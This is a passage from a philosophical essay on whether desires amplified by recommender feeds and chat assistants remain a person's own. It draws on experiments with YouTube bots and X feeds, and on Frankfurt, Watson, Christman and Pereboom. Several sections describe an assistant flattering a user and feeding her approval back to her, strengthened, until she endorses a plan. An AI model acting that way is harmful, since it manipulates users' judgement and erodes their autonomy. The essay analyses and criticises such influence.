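The method still picks up something real. It flagged about 4% to 5% of ratings as affected in a collection of jokes with no recommender, 27% on Netflix, and between 28% and 38% in three datasets from the film site MovieLens, with higher shares in the larger datasets. But it also flagged 15% to 22% of ratings on beer and wine sites, against 12% for fine foods. This surprised Sinha and colleagues, who suggest that drinkers may agree about things like the age of a wine. If they are right, the method has counted shared taste as the influence of a machine. They call the true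 ratings "a convenient fiction", and their definition of "true" even includes the effects of advertisements and friends.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) made a better comparison because they could run the system again. For each of 125 real people, most of whom watched some far-right material, they had four automated accounts watch the same 60 videos from that person's viewing history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar. On average, these three ended up with less partisan videos than the real person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material.

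Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences and that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, make it more moderate. They calculate a user's preference as the partisanship of what the user watched minus the partisanship of what the rule-following account watched. This is an odd measure of preference, because a person who loved every video YouTube suggested, and watched them all in order, would have a preference of zero.

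The more serious problem is that an automated account has no wants that recommendations could change. In the illustrative model's terms, the experiment comes close to measuring g, which was below 1 for partisan videos, but it cannot measure b. The real people had been using YouTube for some time, so the tastes that the accounts copied may already have been shaped by earlier recommendations. If researchers ran the same test on Ana after her year of scrolling, when her want had settled at 2.5, they would treat all of it as her preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also caution that the accounts squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, that the histories came only from desktop computers, and that the results may not apply to the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

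In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right viewing history switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, though a few remained on the homepage. YouTube's record of a person's tastes can apparently fade quickly, but the experiment could not show how long the tastes themselves would last.

### Switching a feed on and off

Testing a system's effect on desires requires real people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active X users in the United States to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. They assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people finished the study. Some had to switch the algorithm on, and others had to switch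 it off.

Compared with people who stayed on X's chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, and less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. The overall shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, also found no political effects.

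Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by whom people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was turned off, so the algorithm still influenced their chronological feeds. This resembles the version of the illustrative model in which Ana's resting level moves, so part of the increase remains after she leaves.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised only which feed people used during the study, not which feed they started on. The 24% of participants who started on the chronological feed had already switched away from X's default setting, and they may be unusual in ways that make them easier to influence. The comparison within each starting group is sound, but some of the difference between the two groups' results could come from the people in them.

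The study is useful here because it recorded how participants ranked policy areas by priority as well as what they clicked on. Their engagement and priorities both changed, but their attachment to a party did not. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change. If wants behave similarly, a few weeks of harbours might change what Ana looks at on a Sunday evening well before they change where she thinks she belongs.

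Other experiments change the order of posts instead of turning the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues cite one that used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down on X, and found that this influenced how users felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared five alternative ranking systems with a control group among 9,386 social media users, and combined records of their behaviour with repeated surveys of attitudes. This design can detect a ranking that changes what people do without changing what they think, or the reverse. It compares feeds with each other, so it cannot show what participants would have thought without a feed.

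Even a perfect experiment of this kind gives only an average for a group. On X, 25.2% of those who switched the algorithm on called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who left it off. Taken at face value, these figures imply that at least a fifth of the people who held that opinion in the first group would not have held it on the chronological feed. The data don't show who those people are, and each of them could correctly say that most people who share their opinion would have held it anyway.

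Ana could come closest to an experiment by switching her feed off and on in randomly chosen months and recording how strong her desire is each month. That would work if the feed's effects faded quickly. If they last, as they seem to on X, they would carry over into the months without the feed, and the trial would underestimate them.

### Choosing a baseline

Estimates of how much a system has shaped a person's desires can differ depending on whether the baseline is a chronological feed, a rule-following account or a year without the feed. Carroll and colleagues make their baseline explicit. They compare the preference changes they predict a recommender would cause with "safe shifts", which are changes the recommender's designers have decided to trust.

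To make the predictions, the researchers train a neural network on lists a recommender has shown people and the items they picked. The network learns to estimate a person's current preferences in a way that predicts her next pick. The researchers can then test a recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender produces a list, the network predicts which item the person would pick, that item is added to her history, and the process repeats. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, the method has to assume a formula that connects them to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such a formula can't be inferred from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed. In simulation, the predictions remained good when the formula was somewhat wrong.

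Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from a safe shift as the difference between how much a person values the items she chose and how much she would have valued them with the safe preferences. If Ana now gets 5 units of value from a week of harbour houses, and would have got 2 with her January preferences, the distance is 3.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the person's initial preferences, and what they call natural preference shifts, the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that chose at random. In their simulation, they trained a recommender to maximise long-term engagement. The items users chose from it scored 7.49 by the preferences those users had come to have, but −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. The users had come to value things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. When Carroll and colleagues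 also rewarded the recommender for doing well by the two baselines, those scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, which they describe as a slight drop, although it is about 30%.

The users in these experiments were simulated, with preferences represented as directions on a circle. The researchers deliberately designed the simulation so that a recommender could gain by shifting those preferences. The results show that the method can detect this kind of manipulation where it exists, but not how much of it real feeds contain.

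The choice of baseline would matter just as much with real people. Suppose Ana's want rises from 1 to 2.5 over the year, but would have fallen to 0.8 without the feed, because her job got better, and risen to 1.4 with a feed of random houses. The feed has then added 1.5 compared with her starting level, 1.7 compared with no feed, and 1.1 compared with the random feed. All three figures are correct, and more data would not reduce them to one.

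Each baseline also has drawbacks. Using initial preferences counts every change as a departure, including what Ana learned from her visit in February. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they were. Ideally, they would define a natural shift as the change in someone who could see and take in all the content there is, with no system selecting it for her. They use random recommendations as a stand-in, but a random feed also influences people. In their simulation, it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking recommenders. On a real property site, a random feed would reflect whatever was for sale, so if most of the listings were city flats, it might draw Ana back towards the city.

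When the system is removed, people fill the gap with something else, so removal is a less neutral comparison than it sounds. Hosseinmardi and colleagues mention research finding that the closure of Parler, a right-wing social network, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content its users consumed, because they found it elsewhere. If Ana deleted her property app, she might spend the evenings watching programmes about people who move to the seaside. Comparing her desires with and without the app would then show how the app differs from television, which may not be what she wanted to know.

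Calling any of these shifts safe also means judging which influences on a person are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues present their baselines as cautious starting points and accept that these will sometimes flag harmless changes. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to prevent manipulation. But a want that is far from the baseline may still be Ana's own.

### Dividing one want between two causes

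Suppose all these problems were solved. Everyone has agreed on a baseline, and a perfect experiment has shown how strong Ana's want would be in every combination of circumstances. One cause is her own leaning towards the coast, which is the resting level of 1 in the model. The other is the system, with g = 1.2. The want settles at these levels:

| | No system | System |
|---|---|---|
| **No leaning** | 0 | 0 |
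| **Leaning** | 1 | 2.5 |

The system produces nothing without the leaning, because it works by multiplying a want and has nothing to multiply.

The percentages of a want that depend on each of its causes can add up to more than 100%. Without the system, the want falls from 2.5 to 1, so 60% of it depends on the system. Without the leaning, it falls to 0, so 100% depends on the leaning. These add up to 160% because 1.5 of the 2.5 needs both causes, so it is counted in both figures.

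This difficulty would not arise if the causes added up. If the system could create a want of 1.5 in someone with no leaning, the leaning would contribute 1 and the system 1.5, and every method would attribute 40% of the want to the leaning and 60% to the system. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat viewing as this kind of sum when they subtract. Sinha and colleagues also use a sum, but they build the recommender's part from people's true ratings, so it would vanish without them, just as the system's part of Ana's want would vanish without her leaning.

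In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution, originally for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. His method adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. If the leaning comes first, it contributes 1, and the system then contributes 1.5. If the system comes first, it contributes 0, and the leaning then contributes 2.5. The leaning's average is 1.75, or 70% of the want, and the system's is 0.75, or 30%.

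These percentages do add up to 100, and Shapley proved that only his method meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, causes that make the same difference get equal shares, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the shares in two combined ventures are the sum of the shares in each. These rules are sensible for dividing money among partners, but in Ana's case they give equal weight to an order in which the system arrives before she likes the sea, although her liking came first. Someone who thinks the order of events matters could use only the real order, which gives 40% to the leaning and 60% to the system.

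The result also depends on how one counts the causes. Suppose the system consists of a feed and an assistant, and neither strengthens the want unless the other is present. Counting them separately gives three causes and six possible orders. The leaning's share falls to 60%, and the feed and the assistant get 20% each. The machines' total rises from 30% to 40% only because they are now counted as two causes.

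The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in 1974, when he wrote about attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to say how much of the wall is due to each. Ana's leaning and her feed combine more like the work of the second pair.

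Lewontin also warned against answering a question about causes with a statistic about differences between people. Suppose Ana's sister has the same feed and a resting level of 2. Ana's want settles at 2.5 and her sister's at 5. The feed has multiplied both by 2.5, yet the whole difference between the sisters comes from their leanings. A study that compared only people with that feed would therefore attribute all the differences between them to their leanings. If it instead compared two people with the same leaning, only one of whom had the feed, it would attribute the whole difference to the feed. Neither result measures how much of Ana's want is due to the feed.

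The causal question does have good answers when it specifies a change, such as how much Ana would want to move after six months without the feed. She could get a rough answer by taking a long break. If her desire to move fell from 2.5 to 1, she would still have to decide which level of desire to act on.

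## Whether endorsing a desire makes it one's own

On Harry Frankfurt's account, Ana can settle this herself. A desire is her own if she wants it to be the one that moves her, whatever made it strong. Frankfurt set this out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* with a reply of his own. If Frankfurt is right, Ana doesn't need to know how much of her desire is due to the feed. But a system that learns what she wants can also learn what she approves of, which is a problem for his account.

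### Frankfurt's three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or move to the coast. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act her will. People also have desires about their desires, but these don't always concern the will. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

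Many people who lie in bed looking at harbour houses are probably like the doctor. They enjoy the longing and have no intention of leaving the city. If Ana were one of them, she could be glad of the longing and still be horrified to find that she had resigned because of it. Her friends would have to ask whether she wants to act on it, because she might like having it even if she doesn't.

Frankfurt compares three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he can reasonably say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires wins, though he may reason very well about how to get the drug. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if the craving faded he would try to renew it. His will isn't free,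 because he would take the drug whether or not he wanted the craving to move him. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

Ana could be any of the three. She might delete the property app every Monday and reinstall it by Wednesday, hating herself. She might carefully compare rents and train times but never ask whether she wants this longing to decide where she lives. Or she might be glad of the longing and go back to the app to revive it if it weakened during a break from the feed. In this last case, the longing is her own on Frankfurt's account, even if the feed caused nearly all of it.

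That would not excuse the feed's designers. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick different switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. If he is right, Ana's share of the responsibility and the platform's need not add up to 100%, and the decision is no less hers even if the platform did a great deal to bring it about.

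### What the test gets right

Frankfurt can explain why people disown some of their desires. Both of the unwilling addict's desires are his in the ordinary sense, since nobody else has them, yet he sides with one against the other. The lawyer who would rather paint is in a similar position. On a theory that counted only the strength of desires, she would most want to practise law, because that is what she does every day.

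The test also doesn't require an uncaused self. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought that a free agent starts a chain of events that nothing else causes. Frankfurt objects that a rabbit might perform the same miracle when it moves its leg, and that Chisholm gives no reason to care whether a movement is miraculous or ordinary. On Frankfurt's account, someone could be causally determined to have the will she wants. This is an advantage in Ana's case, since hardly any desire would count as her own if outside causes disqualified it.

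Endorsement also gives people a say in what counts as their own, and writers on online influence have used it this way. According to *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Susser and colleagues hold that autonomous people reflectively endorse both the ends of their actions and the grounds for them. The second requirement is a useful addition, since Ana might approve of moving and still be dismayed to learn that she sent the letter because the assistant had called her brave.

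Susser and colleagues ask for reflection, but Frankfurt himself allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. By that standard, Ana could endorse her desire in two seconds, between one picture of a harbour and the next.

### The regress

A second-order volition is itself a desire. If Ana's wish to move is her own because she wants to act on it, something has to make that second desire hers too, and a third desire would need the same explanation. Frankfurt replies that a person can commit herself so decisively to a first-order desire that no question about higher levels remains. Someone who wants without reservation to act on her desire to concentrate on her work has no need to ask whether she wants to want that.

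In his reply, "Free Agency" (1975), Watson calls decisive commitment arbitrary if it only means that the person refuses to go up another level. He asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. Adding them to a conflict just adds more competing desires. He argues that if decisive commitment is what matters, the levels are unnecessary, because Ana could commit herself directly to moving.

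I think Watson wins this exchange, and Frankfurt kept looking for a better answer. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* traces his attempts, which include wholeheartedness and satisfaction. A wholehearted person has made up her mind and has no reservations about the desire that moves her. A satisfied person has no inclination to change how her desires stand. Since satisfaction is the absence of unrest and not another desire, it doesn't need a further desire to support it.

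Peeters accepts that Frankfurt stops the regress, but argues that identification is too strong to be a criterion for being a person and satisfaction too weak. Wholeheartedness and satisfaction raise similar doubts as tests of whose desire it is. Ana might leave the city in tears, with part of her still wanting to stay, and few would deny that she left of her own will. She might also be perfectly satisfied because she hasn't thought about it since spring.

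Frankfurt (2005) treats reason and love as central to both what motivates people and what constrains their motivation. Love is a better basis than contentment for calling a desire one's own, because Ana can't just decide to love the sea. But she may grow to love it by looking at it every evening.

### Values, plans and coherence

Watson thinks Frankfurt starts from the wrong question. People usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires to be moved by, and they sometimes choose something they had felt no desire for until then. Watson therefore distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in the injury. A person's values are the aims and principles that she would, when calm and not deceiving herself, put forward as making up a good and defensible life.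 She acts freely to the extent that her values determine what she does.

This also answers Watson's own complaint about authority. A person can reject any one of her values from the standpoint of the others, but if she rejected all of them at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge.

Under Watson's distinction, a desire Ana doesn't value can still give her a reason to act, because an unsatisfied craving is unpleasant. But that is only a reason to get rid of the craving, and Watson points out that tranquillisers or a cold shower might do that as well as getting what one craves. Ana can therefore ask whether she would be just as happy for the longing to stop as for it to come true. If so, she has a reason to delete the app but little reason to move.

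In *Identification, Decision, and Treating as a Reason* (1996), Michael Bratman argues that to identify with a desire is to decide to treat it as a reason, and to treat it as one when reasoning, planning and acting. He adds in *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) that adults see themselves as persisting through long projects, which they begin, develop and complete. According to a review of his *Structures of Agency* essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his theory relies heavily on intentions and policies about one's own deliberation.

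Ana would have such a policy if she regularly gave weight to living by the sea when she made other decisions. She might turn down a promotion that tied her to the city, or start saving for a deposit. A policy like this more plausibly represents her own will than another desire would, because it connects what she does in June with what she decided in January.

Planning alone doesn't make a desire one's own, though. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, points out that an unwilling addict can have stable intentions: the addict may arrange the money and the dealer weeks ahead and still wish he were free of the drug. Bratman could reply that this addict plans around his craving without accepting it as a reason. That seems right, but it makes ownership depend on what the addict accepts, which is close to where Frankfurt began.

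Laura Ekstrom (1993), in *A coherence theory of autonomy*, argues that a person's preferences are her own when they cohere with the other things she prefers and accepts. Ana's wish fits her hatred of commuting and her idea of a quiet life, but conflicts with her closeness to friends in the city. The lawyer is a harder case because her wish to paint fits badly with almost everything she has done since she was 18, yet may be more her own than any of that. A coherence theory therefore has to give more weight to what she cares about on reflection than to the life she has built.

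*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* denies that reflection can make a desire one's own. It argues that modest requirements for rational self-appraisal face clear counterexamples, while demanding ones exclude people who plainly govern themselves. It proposes asking instead whether a person's actions come from her substantive commitments, regardless of what procedure she has gone through.

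### When the system returns the approval as well

All these tests assume that whatever judges a desire is independent enough of it to do so. That assumption may be false in a linked system. Suppose Ana tells her assistant that she likes the person she is becoming, someone who wants a slower life by the water. The assistant can now record her approval, return it to her and read her response, just as it did with the desire. When it writes "This is so you" in the next chat, she agrees a little more warmly than before.

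A second-order desire is a desire, so the earlier equation for Ana's want can also describe her approval. Suppose her approval starts at its resting level of 1, and once it reaches 2 she will sincerely say that she wants the longing to move her. If the system returns her approval unchanged, it stays at 1 and she never says so. If the system returns it 20% stronger in each round, with a and b still 0.1 and 0.3, her approval passes 2 after about 27 rounds. At one round a week, she fails Frankfurt's test in January but passes it in July, solely because the system exaggerated her approval.

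Those numbers are invented, and approval may be much harder to change than a passing want. But there is some evidence that it can change. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had one conversation with an agreeable assistant were surer afterwards that they had been in the right, which is a judgement about their own conduct, than people who talked to a critical one. Nobody has measured whether approval and desire grow together over months of use.

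Replacing second-order desires with another criterion doesn't remove the problem. If the criterion is her values, the assistant can restate Ana's values, giving the coast a little more weight each time. It can draft her plans, keep them on file and remind her of them. It can use a year of stored chats to show how well the coast fits with everything else about her. It can even make her more wholehearted just by never mentioning the friends she would miss.

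Watson saw part of this difficulty in 1975, when he noted that some desires colour a person's judgement while they last, so that the thing she craves seems worth having only when she craves it. His remedy is to rely on what she judges in a cool moment. This works for a drinker who will be sober in the morning, but not for Ana, because her feed is still there in the morning. In his introduction to the 1982 volume, Watson asks whether the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and adds in a footnote that the point applies equally to his own essay.

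In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) raises the same problem for any account based only on how a person's attitudes relate to each other. Those attitudes may agree perfectly even if oppressive upbringing or manipulation produced all of them. Graff's example is the philosopher Thomas Hill's "deferential wife", who willingly puts her husband's interests before her own because she was raised to.

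Frankfurt could accept all this and keep his view. He never claimed that second-order volitions had to come from inside a person, and he could say that Ana's approval is hers wherever it came from, while the platform is fully responsible as well. This is a consistent account of ownership, but it makes endorsement useless for telling Ana's own will apart from one that a machine has strengthened and returned, because she would give the same sincere answer in both cases.

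### Asking again, away from the system

An obvious fix is to ask Ana when she is away from the feed and the assistant. She could stop using both for three months and write down every couple of weeks whether she still wants the wish to guide what she does. She could also spend a wet weekend in the town and listen to a friend who thinks the plan is mad argue against it. If she still endorsed the wish at the end, her endorsement would count for much more than one given in the middle of a chat.

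Each part of this deals with a different weakness. Time away removes approval that depends on the system's constant encouragement. In the illustrative model, that approval would fade as a want does and soon fall back below the level at which Ana says yes. Asking more than once keeps a single good or bad day from deciding the answer. The contrary arguments supply what the feed left out, such as the people who moved to the coast and came back.

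The repair still misses approval that has become lasting. If Ana's resting level has risen, some of the increase will last however long she stays away, as the effect of X's algorithm on opinions seems to have done. By now she may have made friends in the town, and she may have an answer to every objection her friend raises because she has already discussed them with the assistant.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction. The friend wants Ana to stay and is very persuasive, so if Ana gives in, she may have only replaced the machine's influence with the friend's. A timid person might fail such a test with every wish she has. Having someone argue for the coast as well would be fairer, but then somebody has to decide how hard each side should push.

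Failing is therefore more informative than passing. If Ana's approval collapses after six weeks and a look at the bus timetable, she has good reason not to send the letter. If it survives, she knows she can hold it without daily encouragement and despite some unwelcome facts, but she still can't tell whether it was firm from the start or became so during the year.

### Reasons that fit, and judgement handed over

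Graff offers a check that doesn't depend on how Ana feels about her desire. His invented user, Alice, has decided to spend some of her free evenings learning French. One evening her feed shows her posts of friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her life. It then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. The feed has learnt that people like her click on such advertisements in that mood.

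Alice may have had a good reason to go to the concert, so Graff requires more than good reasons. The reasons a person acts on must also fit, often enough, with their commitments, projects and life plans. One concert hardly matters, but if the feed keeps drawing Alice towards whatever her mood makes attractive, her evenings will no longer follow from anything she decided, even if every outing was reasonable. Graff adds that the feed could detect a mood she already had, rather than cause one, and time the advertisement to suit it.

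Graff presents his examples as illustrations of a risk and notes that findings on social media and self-esteem are somewhat inconclusive. His argument also depends on feeds pulling people away from commitments they still hold. This is easier to see in Alice's case, where the concert interrupts her project, than in Ana's, where after a year the coast is her project.

Graff recognises that commitments can give way like this. If Alice never manages to study, she may begin to doubt that she cares about French, and eventually that she is curious about languages at all. By then, going out every night fits her commitments. So the check works best early, while the old commitments still conflict with what the feed suggests. Applying it to Ana now would require a list of what she cared about before the houses appeared. A mismatch with that list would still prove little by itself, because Graff rightly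 allows people to change their commitments when they learn something new.

Ana's ability to reflect may also have weakened. *Situating Vulnerability* describes a satisfied user who has gradually handed over her judgement. She has stopped forming her own reasons, tolerating indecision and consulting people who could disagree with her, but she could still endorse both her desire and the way she arrived at it. The paper argues that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. If it has happened to Ana, three months away might show only that she is out of practice at making up her mind.

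To look for signs, she could try to explain, without opening the app, why she wants to go, and see whether she can do more than repeat the assistant's phrases. She could also ask herself when she last talked about it to someone who thought she was wrong, and whether she has left any decision open overnight in the past few months.

But Ana's satisfaction with the wish shouldn't count as evidence against her. If being unhappy with it shows that it isn't hers, and being happy with it shows that the machine has influenced her, nothing she says could count in her favour. *Situating Vulnerability* asks systems to treat a user's account of her situation as evidence, not as a symptom. Ana's friends should do the same, and doubt her only if they have a particular reason, such as finding that she can't name a single thing she would miss about the city.

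## Whether it matters how a desire was formed

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two colleagues, Ann and Beth. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. The dean wants her to publish more, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete. Beth now works as hard as Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it as completely as Ann approves of hers.

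Frankfurt's test cannot distinguish between the two women. Beth wants her love of philosophy to move her, values the work, and plans her weeks around it. Yet most people who hear the story think Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, draws the usual conclusion that if two people match in everything they now think and want, only their pasts can explain why one governs herself and the other doesn't.

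Some philosophers instead look for a hidden difference in the present. David Shoemaker suggests that a victim of mind control cannot critically examine or change the values she has received. Weimer answers that the brainwashers can leave this ability intact and make the new value so central to Beth's outlook that she judges everything else by it and seldom questions it. A value that grew slowly can become just as central. If Ana's firm offers her a promotion, for example, she may first ask how far the new office is from the sea.

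Frankfurt accepts the odd result. Talbert (2009) reports in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt still holds someone responsible for what she does, even if others have altered her mind by the most invasive means, provided she has the right attitudes to the desires that move her. Talbert largely agrees. He discusses another of Mele's victims, also called Beth, whom manipulators turn into a psychological copy of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, it is reasonable to blame her, because the malice is real however she acquired it. This is persuasive about blame, which depends on how one person treats another, but less helpful about ownership. The philosopher who used to care about other things lost something when the brainwashers erased them, and nothing in her present attitudes reflects that loss.

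Ana's year was much milder than this. Nobody erased her values, the change took months, and it began with something she already liked. Even if it matters how a desire was formed, hers may not have been formed in the wrong way.

### What Ana would have resisted

John Christman proposed a test of a desire's history in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions. In plainer words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

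1. she did not resist its development when she paid attention to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Beth presumably fails the first condition, because she had good reasons for her old values and would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them.

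Ana paid no attention to how her desire was growing, so in her case the first condition depends on what she would have done if she had. If a friend had told her in January that the app would show her more of the places she liked, she would probably have shrugged. If the friend had said that it would return her desire to her 20% stronger each time, until she wanted the coast two and a half times as much, she might have deleted it. Both descriptions fit the illustrative model of amplification, so there may be no single answer to whether Ana would have resisted. Similarly, the writers who disliked the idea of AI exaggerating their political views usually preferred its paragraphs.

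The answer also depends on when Ana gives it. The condition is about the time when the desire was developing. By December she already loves the coast, so she will tend to approve of whatever led her there.

As for the second condition, hypnosis clearly inhibits reflection. Christman notes that hypnosis and subliminal messages make people want something, rather than stopping them from doing what they want. A feed is a weaker case, because although Ana often scrolled when she was too tired to think, she also spent a year of mornings on the train with nothing to stop her from reflecting. The assistant is more worrying, because if she had begun to have doubts, she might well have taken them to the assistant, which had been praising the plan for months.

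The third condition demands little rationality. Christman requires that a person's beliefs do not obviously contradict one another and that her preferences are transitive. If Ana ranks the coast above the city and the city above the mountains, she must also rank the coast above the mountains. She can meet this standard even if the feed has shown her only people who were happy with their move, because beliefs based on a biased sample can be consistent. She fails the condition if she deceives herself, for example by repeatedly finding excuses not to open the bus timetable because she suspects what is in it. If she sincerely but wrongly remembers always wanting to live by the sea, as the students misremembered their views on busing, she is mistaken but not deceiving herself.

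Christman's test works better than a list of forbidden methods when a person has chosen to be influenced. He argues that, for any process said to destroy autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. Suppose Ana knew that she talks herself out of every big change, and told her assistant in January to keep pressing her about the coast. The assistant would then be carrying out her own decision by nagging her.

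The test works less well when the influence begins early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports an objection from Paul Benson about a successful 18-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on them. Benson doubts that she would have resisted if she had watched this idea take hold, because it is so deeply ingrained. Unlike Ana, who had most of her opinions before the houses appeared, a child who grows up with feeds and assistants could be in the same position as the student.

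Mele objects that a good origin is not enough to make a desire autonomous. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to become a heroin addict so that she can experience the craving herself. She develops the desire autonomously, but later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the desire, which she can't do. Mele therefore adds that a person who cannot shed a desire has it autonomously only if she does not currently judge, rationally, that she should shed it.

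Weimer explains that, on part of Mele's account in *Autonomous Agents*, a person is compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and this left her practically unable to shed it. Beth's case is meant to meet both conditions, but Ana's meets neither very well. The feed worked through Ana's attention and choices, although she never used them to decide how much the coast should matter to her. She can probably still shed the desire if she wants to and stays away from the app for long enough.

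Christman has since changed his test a good deal. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), his reply to Mele, he thought his focus on desires was too narrow. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the version from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, which applies to a person's basic values and commitments. She must be able to act on them and reflect on them critically. She must also be such that she would not feel alienated from any of them if she reflected on it, under various conditions, without distortion and knowing how it came about. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life.

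Ana now has to look at a record of the year and see whether she can accept the result, rather than work out whether she would have stopped the process in January. This is more practical, since someone could show her the logs. But Weimer argues that her reaction will depend on her present state of mind, so the new test has the same trouble with psychological twins as Frankfurt's. A sufficiently thorough brainwashing would leave Beth grateful to the dean. Christman himself says in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), that it is unclear whether a focus on personal history avoids the problems of tests based on reflection.

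Quante adds that "alienation" is ambiguous. If any reservation counts as alienation, hardly anyone will pass the test. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes few people beyond those who cannot present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others, and Ana could wince at the logs and still pass. Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous unless someone has grounds to challenge that presumption.

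### From brainwashing to upbringing

A historical test has to explain how brainwashing differs from the ordinary influences that shape everyone. Derk Pereboom argues in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that no difference between them matters to moral responsibility. He describes four versions of a murder that a man called Plum commits for selfish reasons. In each version, Plum endorses the desire he acts on, doesn't act on an irresistible urge, and would have responded to different reasons. The versions differ in what made him reason selfishly. This table's last column gives an invented parallel for Ana.

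| Case | What shapes Plum's reasoning | A parallel for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his mental states from moment to moment | An implant produces each wish for the coast |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Designers gave her a taste for the sea before she was born |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly when he was too young to resist | A feed has surrounded her with harbours since childhood |
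| 4 | He had a normal upbringing, in a world where earlier events determine everything | Her parents took her to the sea every summer |

Pereboom thinks it is clear that Plum isn't responsible in case 1. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a world like that. He argues that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does in all four cases.

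Michael McKenna defends the view that people can be responsible whatever their history, even if earlier events determine what they do. He reverses Pereboom's argument by starting from case 4, in which an ordinary man murders for gain. McKenna argues that it is at least an open question whether this man is responsible, and that Pereboom cannot assume he isn't. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, it is also an open question whether the man in case 1 is responsible. McKenna thinks this sounds wrong partly because people picture a puppet, when the case describes someone who thinks, cares and decides as fully as anyone else. Pereboom replies that people feel sure about the ordinary murderer because they don't see the causes of his action, and that the neuroscientists make such causes visible. Which argument is more convincing depends largely on whether one is surer about case 1 or case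 4.

Both arguments are about responsibility, but they have consequences for Ana if a feed's influence differs from that of an upbringing only in degree. If Pereboom is right, Ana deserves neither praise nor blame for moving, whether she got the wish from the feed or from her parents. If McKenna's approach also works for ownership, her wish can be fully hers, and could be even if an implant had produced it. Neither view would let her friends treat the feed's influence as worse than her parents' merely because it came from a machine.

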